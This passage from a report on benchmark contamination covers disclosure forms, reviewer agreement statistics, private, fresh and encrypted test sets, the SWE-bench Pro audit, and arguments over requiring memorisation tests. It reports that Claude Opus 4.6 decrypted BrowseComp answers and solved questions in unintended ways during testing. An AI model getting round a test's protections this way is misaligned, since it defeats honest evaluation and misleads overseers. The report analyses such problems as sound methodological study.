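| Regeneration | No procedure published | Makers published the program that selects trials and writes questions |
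| Memorisation test (added) | Completion test on 100 problems: 9 long passages reproduced word for word | Completion test on 100 questions: none reproduced |

"Controlled" can be misleading in the distributional entry for School Physics. In the form, it means that the authors measured and reported the effect of altering the problems. They found a drop of 5 points, which is larger than chance would explain. The original scores may have been inflated, or the altered problems may be harder.

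In the memorisation test, the model reproduced nine long passages from School Physics, so its training data very probably contained those problems or copies of them. The clean result for Trial Forecast is nearly worthless, because the questions did not exist when the developer released the model. The risk there is that the training data included reports of the tr
results, which a completion test cannot detect.

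A paper that followed only the proposed rule would report "positive" for School Physics and "negative" for Trial Forecast. Many readers would trust the Trial Forecast score too much. The full record would also show them the temporal entry.

The validator would accept this record but warn that the Trial Forecast entry lacks subgroups and the School Physics entry lacks a procedure. It could not check whether the authors made only one attempt at each question. A reviewer could confirm when the makers published each dataset, but not when the developer stopped collecting training data.

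For a paper with six models and ten datasets, the form would produce sixty records, but much of their content would repeat. The regeneration entry depends only on the dataset, and the elicitation budget will often be the same throughout. Authors should print the shared entries once and put the rest in a table. They should keep the record in the paper itself, since Williams and colleagues found nine papers whose links to supporting material had expired.

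### Would two reviewers agree?

If a conference required such a record, its reviewers would have to decide whether each paper complied. The coders in the audit by Angulo and colleagues had a similar task and often disagreed.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each coder assigned the same mix of codes at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

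Suppose two reviewers check 100 papers for a statement about contamination. Each answers "yes" for 50 papers, and they agree on 80. They would agree on 50 by chance, so κ = (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Now suppose such statements are rare, each reviewer answers "yes" for only 10 papers, and they agree on 90. Because both nearly always answer "no", they would agree on 82 by chance, and κ falls to (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44 even though they agree more often.

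The audit used a weighted κ, which gives half credit when one coder records a full report and the other records only a mention. The median κ across the audit's eight variables was 0.21, and no variable scored above 0.35. On average, the weighted agreement was 0.759 and the agreement expected by chance was 0.693, which gives (0.759 − 0.693)/(1 − 0.693) ≈ 0.21. When one of the coders judged five documents a second time, κ between the two attempts was 0.84.

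The next table covers the five types of contamination in the 29 documents that the coders judged after their training phase. AC2 is another measure of agreement, less affected when one answer is much more common than the others. Angulo and colleagues decided in advance that AC2 should be at least 0.6.

| Type of contamination | Same code | Weighted κ | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 69% | 0.33 | 0.68 |
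| Derivative | 79% | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Temporal | 83% | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Distributional | 79% | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Acquired | 55% | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The zeros are less bad than they look, because documents almost never reported controls for derivative or distributional contamination, and the coders mostly agreed that there were none. It is unclear whether they would also agree about documents that did report such controls.

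The coders really did fail to agree on acquired contamination, since both measures of agreement are low. They still disagreed in 18 documents after receiving the same written clarification. In ten of these, they disagreed about whether the model had any way to obtain answers during the test, which they had to decide before considering what the document said about it. Finding the first capability score in the text sounds mechanical, but they chose different benchmarks in 10 of 35 documents.

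These coders had a detailed manual, a list of search terms and a practice round. Conference reviewers usually have none of these, and they must also judge the rest of the paper. If reviewers had to decide whether a paper's contamination controls were adequate, its acceptance could depend quite heavily on which reviewer it got.

There are reasons to expect somewhat better agreement under a reporting rule. The coders had to infer the answers from documents whose authors had never seen the form, while reviewers would have a completed record in front of them. Once chance is allowed for, the coders also agreed better about whether a document mentioned something at all than about whether it reported it fully. When Angulo and colleagues reduced the scale to "mentioned" and "absent", κ for all variables together rose from 0.46 to 0.56. When they reduced it to "fully reported" and "not fully reported",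 κ rose only to 0.49. (Pooling the variables gives higher values than the median of 0.21 because it lowers the agreement expected by chance, not because the coders agreed more.)

The poor agreement may also be partly due to these two coders. With only one pair, we cannot tell whether the manual was unclear or the two coders read differently. In *Measuring what Matters*, a second expert reviewed 46 of the benchmark papers, and the average agreement was 0.52, which suggests that judging the methods of a benchmark paper is difficult even for specialists. The figure does not prove that those experts were more consistent than these coders, because it comes from a different version of kappa and from other questions.

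In practice, reviewers should have to judge as little as possible. A program can check that a paper has an entry for every model and dataset, that each "unknown" comes with a reason, and that each memorisation test has a name, a number of items and a result. Reviewers could then concentrate on the datasets that support the paper's main claim and judge whether that claim is too strong given the record. Nobody has yet tried this with real submissions. Angulo and colleagues have rewritten the rules that caused most of the disagreement but have not tested the new versions. They plan to study next whether authors can complete the form.

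## Private, fresh and protected test sets

A disclosure record helps readers judge a score on a benchmark that may have been in the model's training data. Some critics would prefer benchmarks that couldn't have been in the training data at all. Benchmark makers can keep the items private, keep writing new ones, or publish them in a form that developers can't train on.

### Private tests

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues separate a benchmark's content from its design. The content is the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules. The design is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. They recommend keeping the content private and publishing the design, as the College Board does with the SAT, a US college admission test. The board keeps current questions confidential but publishes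 test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

AI tests are harder to keep secret than the SAT because the company behind a closed model receives every question in full, while a student remembers only a few. Truong and colleagues therefore want benchmark makers to rotate or regenerate private items, or to limit how often models are tested on them.

Readers must also trust whoever holds a secret test. Scale AI runs private leaderboards called SEAL and also supplies training data to developers, so its clients may have trained their models on tasks that resemble the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests face recognition software on secret images, has no such commercial interest. Developers can still report results selectively when test items are private. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where users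 vote on answers to their own prompts, and published only the strongest.

Developers' internal benchmarks are the extreme case of private test sets. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of Expert-SWE, on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks or how it checked them.

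Private tests are also expensive to write, which can keep them small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten tasks built on private code that the company licensed from other businesses. The company tested eight combinations of model and software, running each combination eight times per task, for a total of 640 runs. Repeated attempts make the result on each task more reliable, but a single task still accounts for up to 10 percentage points of the score.

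### What the saturation study measured

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and found no sign that keeping test data private slows saturation. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score so far. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth best and SE the standard error of the difference between them, the saturation index is

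S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

An S near 1 means the top five models are practically tied. On MATH-500 they scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an S of 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7. The 56 public benchmarks and the 4 private ones had similar values.

This result is very weak evidence about contamination. Models can saturate a secret test by learning to do the task, and a leaked test can still separate models if some were more exposed to it than others. Four private benchmarks are also too few to detect any but a very large difference. If two of the four were saturated, for example, a 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%.

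The count of 29 is fairly uncertain because it depends on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues calculated it as if a benchmark with n items had only √n, so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate the results. With the usual standard error, S for MATH-500 would be about 0.14 instead of 0.92. When they used the usual standard error for all 60 benchmarks, the order stayed much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same saturation category.

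The study gives benchmark makers a reason not to rely on secrecy to keep a test useful for ranking the best models. Older and smaller benchmarks tended to be more saturated. But the age trend was not statistically significant by itself, and the link with size comes partly from how the index is calculated, because a test with fewer items has a larger standard error.

### Fresh tests

If an item and its answer did not exist when a developer collected its training data, the model cannot have memorised them. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle by drawing its questions from recent sources such as mathematics competitions, news articles and research papers. In one task, a program inserts typing errors into a new abstract and the model must correct them. Each monthly update replaces about a sixth of the 1,000 questions, so the whole set changes roughly every six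 months. The newest questions stay private for a month.

White and colleagues cite earlier research on Codeforces that supports this approach. Models did much worse on problems published after their training cutoff, and among older problems, they were more likely to solve those that appeared more often on GitHub.

A new model could have seen many of the questions even in a renewed benchmark. Suppose a model has a training cutoff at the end of June and is released on September 1. If LiveBench had kept to its schedule, about half of its questions would have been public before the cutoff. If outsiders more cautiously use the release date instead of the cutoff, they can be sure that only the sixth of the questions still private is new to the model.

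Once benchmark questions are public, the way developers filter web data can make the questions more likely to end up in training data. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of English–French models, tested programs that developers use to select high-quality documents. One ranked benchmark items so highly that keeping only its top 5% of documents would make a leaked item about 20 times as common in the training data. The project's own filter did not have this effect.

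Renewal also makes it hard to compare scores over time. White and colleagues prefer to replace the oldest and the easiest tasks, so an unchanged model will tend to score lower after an update. Suppose 150 of 1,000 questions are replaced. A model that answered 90% of the old ones correctly but 40% of the new ones would score 7.5 percentage points lower overall. The types of task have changed too. LiveBench began with 18 tasks in six categories, while *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) counts 21 datasets in seven. To compare an old model with a new one, researchers need to run both on the same version.

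Keeping LiveBench fresh takes continuing work. To keep the cost manageable, White and colleagues planned to list only 40 to 50 models and run them on about 200 questions a month, which is up to 10,000 answers. A program writes many of the questions, which saves work, but models may then learn the pattern that the questions share. Renewal also hasn't kept LiveBench useful for separating the best models. In the saturation study, its top five models scored around 79%, within 1.1 points of each other, for an S of 0.99.

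### Canary strings and encrypted files

Putting a canary string, a searchable marker, in every file of a dataset takes almost no effort. But it works only if developers search for it and people who copy the questions also copy the string. The string can also serve as a crude memorisation test. A model that reproduces it has probably trained on the benchmark's files, although it could have learned the string from a page that merely quoted it.

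Encrypting the files is the other simple defence, and it does not depend on developers' cooperation. But a capable agent can use a published password as easily as a researcher can. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted the answers to BrowseComp, a test of web research, while taking the test.

Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card that an improved check had found 11 BrowseComp questions that the model, running as a team of agents, had solved in unintended ways. The company blocked the leaked sources and reran those questions. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Readers know the correction was small only because Anthropic reran the questions and published both scores.

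### Tests that models can take but not learn from

Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, propose never publishing the questions as text. Their idea relies on a difference between how a Transformer, the design behind most language models, answers questions and how it learns. When the model reads a question, it computes sets of numbers called keys and values for every token at every layer, and stores them in a KV cache. It can then write its answer from the cache without going back to the words. Ordinary training needs the words themselves, because it adjusts the weights to reduce

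L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where each xₜ is an actual token of the text. The proposed procedure has three steps:

1. The benchmark's makers run each question through a widely used "anchor" model. They publish the resulting cache, the last token's internal state at the next-to-last layer, and the correct answer in plain text.
2. An evaluator converts these numbers into the form that the model under test uses.
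3. The model writes its answer from the converted cache, and the evaluator compares it with the correct one.

A crawler that collected these files would get answers without readable questions. The files seem to offer weaker protection against a developer who wants to cheat than Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest. A model that can answer from a cache assigns some probability to the published answer, and a developer could train the model to raise that probability without knowing the question.

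Attackers may also be able to recover the question. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite an attack that reconstructed text from KV caches. It worked on an older form of the Transformer but much less well on the variants many current models use. Adding noise to the cache would make recovery harder, but might also change the model's answers.

The conversion between models is the least certain step. Al-Lawati and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another with little loss of performance. That makes conversion plausible, but a small loss could still matter when two models' scores are a point or two apart. The paper reports no test of a model on a whole benchmark in this form, so nobody knows yet whether the scores would match those on the original text.

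Researchers who test closed models would gain little from this method for now. Converting a test set to a KV cache requires the model's weights, and the usual interfaces accept text rather than a cache, so the developer would have to run the test. The method also doesn't suit long conversations or agent tasks, where later inputs depend on what the model does. Storage is a smaller problem. An uncompressed cache for 100,000 tokens takes about 50 gigabytes for Llama 2 7B, but Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate that all of MMLU would take about 3.7 gigabytes with compression.

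### Five months of SWE-bench Pro

A replacement benchmark can have less contamination and still be a poor test. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after the audit described earlier, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks from Scale AI. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete official fix. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, also moved its public dashboard to the new benchmark.

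The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. When OpenAI audited the tasks in July, an automatic filter flagged 286 as suspect. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by software engineers, five per task, found 249 (34.1%). *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share at about 30% and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation. Some tests demanded details missing from the task description, some descriptions were misleading, and some tests were so lax that incomplete repairs passed.

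These figures make the top score suspicious. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but by the agents' count only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lax tests were the main fault in only about 30 tasks, so at least 26 of those passes were on tasks with other faults, such as an unstated requirement. The model may have guessed what the tests wanted, worked it out from the surrounding code, or remembered the original fix. OpenAI did not try to separate these explanations.

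OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra points out, so outsiders can't use only the sound tasks to recalculate the scores that developers had already reported. Ganhotra would require every leaderboard to have an "audit trail" that includes the results of any review, the checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. The same should apply to companies' internal benchmarks. As an outsider, OpenAI was able to examine SWE-bench Pro tasks only because Scale AI had made some of them public.

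### What authors would still have to disclose

The proposed rule covers only public datasets, so authors could avoid it by switching to private ones, which readers are least able to check. A paper that reports a score on a private test set should instead disclose who wrote the items, whether the writers have business ties to the developer, which companies have already received the items through an API, and how many versions of the model were tried. Only the holder of the test set can run a memorisation test on it.

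For fresh items, as with Trial Forecast in the sample record, dates are more useful than a memorisation test. Authors should state which version of the benchmark they used, when its items became public, and the model's release date and stated training cutoff. If some items became public before the model's release, authors should report the score on the later items separately.

Even if a benchmark has a canary string or is distributed as an encrypted file, authors still have to report what they know about copies elsewhere. Only the model's developer can say whether it filtered its training data for the string. If converting a dataset to resist contamination worked, authors might not need to test whether a model had memorised the questions' wording. They would then have to show that the converted questions give the same scores as the originals, and disclose whether the material behind the questions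 was already public.

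## The argument for testing every dataset, and the objections

Private and fresh test sets are unlikely to replace public ones soon. Zhang and colleagues call public test sets the industry standard and expect them to stay in use, so readers will continue to see scores on datasets that a model may have been trained on. The argument for the proposed rule has six premises:

1. Exposure can change what a score means.
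2. Readers cannot correct for exposure alone.
3. The available memorisation tests give useful information.
4. Authors are able to run them.
5. Reporting on every dataset prevents selective checking.
6. The benefit of the rule exceeds its cost.

Premises 1 to 4 would justify testing some datasets. Premise 5 extends the duty to all of them, and premise 6 turns good practice into a requirement. This report reconstructs the argument from several writers. Reiter, for instance, advises students to probe models for memorised test data and to be honest about contamination when they publish, but does not propose a rule for all papers. Objections and replies not attributed to anyone are this report's own.

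### Premise 1: exposure can change what a score means

The injection studies leave little doubt about this premise. The main objection is that, even so, memorised test items are the smaller problem. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, study what happens when developers use their knowledge of an evaluation task during training. A developer might add exam-style questions and answers to the pretraining data, or choose the data mix that gives the best scores on popular benchmarks. Neither practice requires any test items, and the paper treats both as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

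The researchers compared 56 models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters, some trained before November 2023 and some after. Around that date, developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. The researchers fitted the equation

A = a · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is a model's accuracy, C the computing its developer spent on pretraining, c the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r the accuracy of a guess. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal computing. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

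They then trained every model on the same additional data before testing it again. The data consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant.

Memorised test items might have explained the original gap, so the researchers also looked at ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks that do not normally use MMLU's format of lettered options. Newer models had no apparent advantage on either. When the researchers put the same questions into MMLU's format, the advantage appeared. Since only the format had changed, practice with it explains the advantage better than memory of the items does.

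This is good evidence about the average difference between two groups of models, but weaker evidence that memorisation matters little, because MMLU dates from 2020 and the older models may have seen it too. If both groups gained equally from exposure, θ would not show it. The average is also weak evidence about any one model. Still, the objection exposes a gap in the rule, because a paper could report negative memorisation tests for every model and one model could still lead only because its developer had prepared it better for that kind of exam.

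### Premise 2: readers cannot correct for exposure alone

Some people accused OpenAI of cheating on the ARC-AGI benchmark with its o3 model, and OpenAI denied it. Zhang and colleagues argue that such accusations, which outsiders can neither confirm nor dismiss, may damage trust more than proven cheating does.

One possible objection is that many readers don't need a corrected score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes two uses of a benchmark. A researcher who uses it as a compass, to find out whether a change to a model helps, needs only the order of the scores. Someone who uses it as a certificate that a model is good enough needs the score itself to be accurate. Exposure that raised all scores equally would preserve their order, so it would mislead only people using the benchmark as a certificate.

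Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the study of 56 models, has also written a book on benchmarks. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls rankings, rather than scores, "the primary scientific export" of machine learning benchmarks. But he does not think rankings of language models are reliable, because the models differ in how much they have been trained for the test, and that can change their order. The AIMS Lab essay likewise argues that a benchmark's direction needs its own evidence.

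Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt, presents him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. His remedy is to let all models prepare equally before testing them, as an examiner might if a weaker student had crammed and a stronger one had not. This does not require detecting exposure. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the approach "fight fire with fire". To check that it works, they gave a group of older models extra practice, which created an advantage much like that of the newer models. Giving all the models further practice removed that advantage.

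So a reader could in principle correct a comparison without any disclosure, but this would mean retraining every model in the paper, which requires the weights or a fine-tuning service, a lot of computing power, and suitable practice data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues concede that such data may be expensive or unavailable for many tasks. Their experiments also gave models equal practice with a task but did not equalise their memory of particular answers, so a model that had memorised the test might keep some of its lead after retraining.

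Readers therefore do need help correcting the score, but the result of a memorisation test does not show how many points to subtract.

### Premise 3: the available tests give useful information

Critics worry most about false reassurance. A reader who sees "no memorisation detected" beside a score may trust the score more than if the paper hadn't mentioned memorisation. For an old and popular benchmark, much of this extra trust would be undeserved because the test has limited power. Zhang and colleagues add that a developer could fine-tune a model to avoid revealing its training data.

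Reiter supplies part of a reply. Without a test, authors must judge for themselves which datasets are safe, and their judgment is unreliable. Researchers have believed data was clean when models had memorised it, and have also believed data had leaked when models had not memorised it. Positive results have also led to action. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created, after finding that three companies' models could reproduce details of it.

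The reply works much better for positive results than for negative ones, so the wording of a negative report matters. "The model reproduced none of the 100 items tested" is less likely to mislead readers than "the dataset is clean".

No one knows how much less likely this is. Angulo and colleagues point out that the literature on model cards and similar records still lacks studies of whether readers understand them. So critics who predict false reassurance and supporters who trust readers to notice the caveats are both relying on intuition.

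### Is a test result like a confidence interval?

Zhang and colleagues compare train-test overlap to the confidence interval that statisticians expect beside an estimate. Their comparison is meant for developers who can search their own training data. A supporter of the rule might extend it to paper authors and argue that a score without a memorisation test is as incomplete as an average without a confidence interval.

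The usual 95% interval for a score p on n independent items is approximately

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on 1,000 items has a 95% confidence interval of about ± 2.5 points. Everyone who applies the standard formula to the same score and number of items gets the same interval, and readers can calculate it themselves if the paper doesn't report it. The interval is also in the same unit as the score, so it is fairly clear how it bears on a difference between two models.

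A memorisation test has none of these advantages. One author might report that a model completed none of ten items, and another that it got a CoDeC score of 45%. Nobody can convert either figure into the other, or into points of inflation. For a closed model, nobody knows the error rate of either test. An agreed procedure would let everyone report the same kind of number, but the error rates would still be unknown.

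There is no agreed measure of overlap either, and Zhang and colleagues take no position on which method is best. They argue that developers should start publishing overlap statistics anyway, each using its preferred method. They expect better and more uniform measures to follow, partly because they think an index that grades developers on openness has already made developers more transparent.

That answer is reasonable for overlap, because searching a known body of text gives a definite result. If the search is described, anyone with access to the data could repeat it or run a better one. The answer is less convincing for memorisation tests on closed models, because more results would not show how often the tests are wrong.

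Supporters can point out that a confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of items. For a score of 80% on MMLU's 14,042 questions, the interval is about ±0.7 points. If exposure has inflated the score by 5 points, the interval makes a wrong figure look precise. Authors who report an interval therefore have good reason to mention exposure as well. But a memorisation test is more like checking a measuring instrument for one known fault than like calculating a confidence interval. A positive result is a warning, while a negative result doesn't rule out other faults.

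Even if researchers agreed on a measure of memorisation, authors might not report it. Statistical tests are far better established than memorisation tests and usually need no further queries to a model, yet *Measuring what Matters* found that few of the papers it reviewed used them.

### Premise 4: authors are able to run the tests

Many authors can run some memorisation test, since anyone who can afford to run a benchmark can also afford to have the model complete ten of its items. Authors who use closed models are often limited to such cheap tests, although readers have the least other evidence about memorisation in those models.

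Zhang et al. and Angulo et al. object that the developer has many of the facts readers want. On this view, the rule assigns the work to people who can do only part of it. A supporter can reply that an incomplete test still provides evidence, and that the rule requires only a test result, not a conclusion about the training data.

The cost of testing could also fall disproportionately on small research groups. Williams and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published software engineering papers about the cost of their experiments, though not about memorisation tests, and received 57 responses. Respondents had spent between $200 and $50,000 on commercial models in the previous year. About 56% did not know whether they could sustain such costs, and 9% believed they could not. About one in eight answers on how to pay for commercial models in future mentioned personal funds.

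A few hundred short queries would hardly change those budgets. Labour is the larger expense, because somebody has to choose a suitable test, write the prompts, inspect ambiguous outputs and explain the result. A company with an evaluation team can spread this work over many papers, while a doctoral student may do it all for one. Free software with sensible defaults would help, as would a rule allowing papers to cite a published result for the same version of the model.

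Williams and colleagues note that companies often withdraw commercial models when they release newer versions. If a reviewer asks for a memorisation test six months after the experiment, the model may no longer be available. With a rule in place, authors would at least know to run the test at the same time as the benchmark.

Testing can also cause the memorisation it is meant to detect. Some completion tests include an item's label in the prompt, and the test that hides a wrong option includes the right answer. If the service trains on users' prompts, the test gives the developer questions with their answers to train on. Using an API that excludes customers' data from training by default reduces this risk, and the rule should require authors to name the interface they used.

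### Premise 5: reporting on every dataset prevents selective checking

Authors have a motive to choose selectively which datasets to test. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) list 44 questionable practices in machine learning research that fall short of fraud but can undermine results, and they blame a strong incentive to report the best score on some metric. Authors who are free to choose can test a dataset that seems safe and skip the one behind their headline result. Requiring tests for every dataset removes that choice.

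A rule that every dataset must be tested still lets authors choose the test, the prompt and the threshold for a positive result, and the choice of test can greatly affect what they report. Suppose a model was trained on a dataset, and an author tries four tests, each with a 50% chance of detecting this. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance that at least one comes back negative is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The author could report only a negative result and still comply with the rule. Real tests would probably make some of the same errors, so the true chance would be lower.

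The rule also covers only the datasets that appear in the paper. An author who finds memorisation on one of six datasets can drop it and publish results for the other five. Readers would then see a negative test for every dataset in the paper.

Both problems have partial remedies. A conference could name a default test for each kind of access and require authors to disclose every other test they ran. Authors could also publish a plan naming their datasets and tests before seeing any results. These measures would make selection harder, but they would also lengthen the rule and add to the work of following it.

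Requiring a memorisation test for every dataset could discourage authors from testing on several, which is one of the precautions that Williams and colleagues recommend. Authors already tend to test narrowly. Only 22% of the 2025 papers in the Williams review tested on more than one programming language, down from 31% in 2023.

### Premise 6: the benefit exceeds the cost

Nobody has measured either side of this comparison. The benefit should be largest where a score informs an important decision. OpenAI, for example, says tracking progress in autonomous software engineering is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. An inflated score could lead to poor decisions under that policy. Most benchmark scores have much smaller consequences.

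The most worrying risk is that disclosure becomes an empty ritual. Angulo and colleagues concede this about their own form, which lists five types of contamination and so gives authors five places to write "controlled" without evidence. They write that "a standard hardened into ritual would be worse than none". It could be worse because completed fields might reassure readers who would otherwise have stayed suspicious. But they also argue that readers currently mistake silence for competence, and that a record that takes little effort would make missing controls visible.

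A required test is somewhat harder to fake than a required claim, because it produces outputs that authors can publish. But an author could still treat it as a formality, running the weakest permitted test on ten items, reporting "negative" and giving contamination no further thought. Requiring authors to publish the prompts and outputs would let a sceptical reader catch the worst cases, though few readers would check them.

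The proposed rule may also put candid authors at a disadvantage. Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as an answer on their form for a similar reason, that "demanding certainty penalizes the reporter who is candid". When two authors use the same model and dataset, the one who runs the more powerful test is more likely to get a positive result. If reviewers treat that result as a fault in the paper, that author is also more likely to be rejected, and authors would soon learn to prefer weak tests.

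The best reply is to instruct reviewers never to reject a paper solely because a test finds memorisation, and to consider only whether the paper's claim is still justified. A rule for all papers also protects candid authors better than voluntary disclosure does, because everyone has to report test results. How well reviewers would follow the instruction is uncertain.

Economic theory offers supporters a further argument. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model the validity of a benchmark as a public good. Let V(B) be the value to society of validity B, which depends on investment I, and let C(I) be the cost of that investment. Society would benefit from more investment until

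V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I),

which is the point where the last dollar brings a dollar's worth of benefit. A private producer receives only a fraction k of the value and stops when k · V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I). Because k is less than 1, the producer stops too early.

The same reasoning applies to a memorisation test. The author does the work, but most of the benefit goes to readers and to other users of the same model and dataset. Authors left to themselves will therefore run too few tests, which is a reason for some kind of rule or subsidy.

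But it is a poor reason for a separate duty on every paper. The result for a given model version and dataset is useful to everyone who combines them. If 100 papers use the same pair, the rule would produce 100 small tests, many of them weak, where one careful public test would give better evidence for less work. Esposito and Zhang themselves recommend public investment in evaluation, with independent governance, and not a duty on individual authors. (Their data on the scarcity of expert evaluators come from micro1, a company in that market, but the public-goods argument does not depend on them.)

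### Four papers under the rule

A paper that evaluated 12 closed models on 20 datasets would need 240 tests under the rule. Completion tests on ten items each would take about 4,800 short queries, half of them to the judge model, which is affordable. But if a person spent five minutes checking each result, that would take 20 hours. With a false positive rate of 5%, there would be 12 false alarms on average even if no model had seen any of the datasets.

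Most of the 240 results would also barely affect the paper's conclusion. If exposure inflates one model's score by 4 points on one dataset, its average over 20 datasets rises by 0.2 points. The authors could first recalculate the ranking with each dataset left out in turn, which needs no new queries, and then test only the datasets that change the order. This would miss a model trained on many of the benchmarks, but a comparison on one fresh dataset would probably be more informative about that than 240 small tests.

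Suppose a paper compares two ways of prompting the same model on 1,000 questions. Without any memorised answers, method A would score 60% and method B 64%. If the model has memorised 200 of the answers and recalls them under both methods, A scores 68% and B 71.2%. Both scores are too high and the gap has shrunk, but the benchmark still ranks B ahead of A, as it should.

The order can reverse if the methods affect recall differently. If B rewords each question, for example, the model may no longer recognise the ones it has memorised. B could then score 64% to A's 68%, even though B is better on new questions. A memorisation test on the original questions would be equally positive whether or not the order had reversed. Researchers would learn more by checking whether the gap between A and B is the same on altered or newly written questions.

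A memorisation test would usually add almost nothing to a paper reporting that models fail. If a model scores 20% on a benchmark, any effect of exposure has probably been to raise that score, which strengthens the finding that the model does badly. However, Wei and colleagues found that exposure to questions in one format lowered accuracy in another, so authors should check that a change of format does not explain the failure.

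A memorisation test matters more when a paper also explains why models fail. Some papers report that models solve well-known problems but fail on altered versions, and conclude that the models had memorised the originals. But the models might fail because the altered problems are harder. Evidence that a model can reproduce the original problems would support the paper's main claim, so reviewers could fairly ask for it.

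A benchmark of factual recall is meant to measure memory, so the wrong memorisation test would give a meaningless positive. A model that can fill in a missing word in a question about swimming at the 1896 Olympics may just know about those Games. A better test would give the model several consecutive questions from the benchmark's file and check whether it produces the next one, which it couldn't do just by knowing about sport. This test is necessary only if the authors use the score to estimate how many other facts the model knows. The rule lets authors choose any test, so they could satisfy it with the missing-word test.

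### Three rival rules

A different rule might put the work elsewhere, or require less of it. The table compares the proposed rule with three others.

| Rule | Who does the work | How often | Evidence it produces | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation test for every dataset | Authors | For every model and dataset in each paper | The model's behaviour | Conferences and journals |
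| Statement for every dataset, with tests where the main claim depends on novelty | Authors | A statement in each paper, and tests in some | Dates and precautions, plus the model's behaviour where it matters | Conferences and journals |
| Overlap report | Developers | Once per model version | A search of the training data | Regulators and large customers |
| Record of the items' history | Benchmark makers | Once per benchmark version | Where items came from and when they became public | Conferences and sites that host datasets |

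Another rule would require a statement about contamination in every paper, and tests only for claims that depend on novelty. A claim depends on novelty if readers would reject it once they learned that the model had seen the test items. "This model can solve new competition problems" is such a claim, while "these models fail at long division" usually is not. Williams and colleagues support requiring the statement. They want every paper to mention contamination as a threat and discuss what its authors did about it. In the four cases above, this rule would require tests roughly where they are useful and spare authors most of the 240 tests.

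Its weakness is that authors again decide what to test. This is less serious here because a reviewer can read the main claim in the abstract and judge whether it depends on novelty, whereas nobody can see a test that an author ran and left out. The statements could also become boilerplate, as many limitations sections have. That would be less likely if authors were asked for specific facts, such as when the items went online and when the model was released, instead of a discussion.

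Zhang and colleagues make the best case for requiring developers to report overlap between their training data and benchmarks. A developer has the training data, chooses which benchmarks to report, and can run one check that serves every later paper on the same model. Zhang and colleagues see memorisation tests as a way for outsiders to verify what developers publish. A developer that reported no overlap would be embarrassed if its model then recited the benchmark.

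Developers could provide better evidence than any author can, though it would still be imperfect, since Zhang and colleagues suspect that even developers may not keep a precise record of every stage of training. Enforcement is a bigger obstacle. A conference can reject a paper, but it has no power over a company that announces its results on its own website. The European Union already requires developers to publish a summary of training content, and it could also require them to report how much that content overlaps with the benchmarks they advertise. Until a body with that kind of power acts, a duty on developers will not help authors or readers.

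Some of the duty could fall on benchmark makers, who can document where their items came from far more easily than hundreds of later users can. They can also make other people's tests more reliable by shuffling the items before publication and holding back a random sample for comparison. Esposito and Zhang would make a benchmark's procedures public, to help readers judge its validity, but protect its current items, because publishing them destroys that validity over time. Makers cannot vouch for later models or test runs, so developers and authors would still have to report on those.

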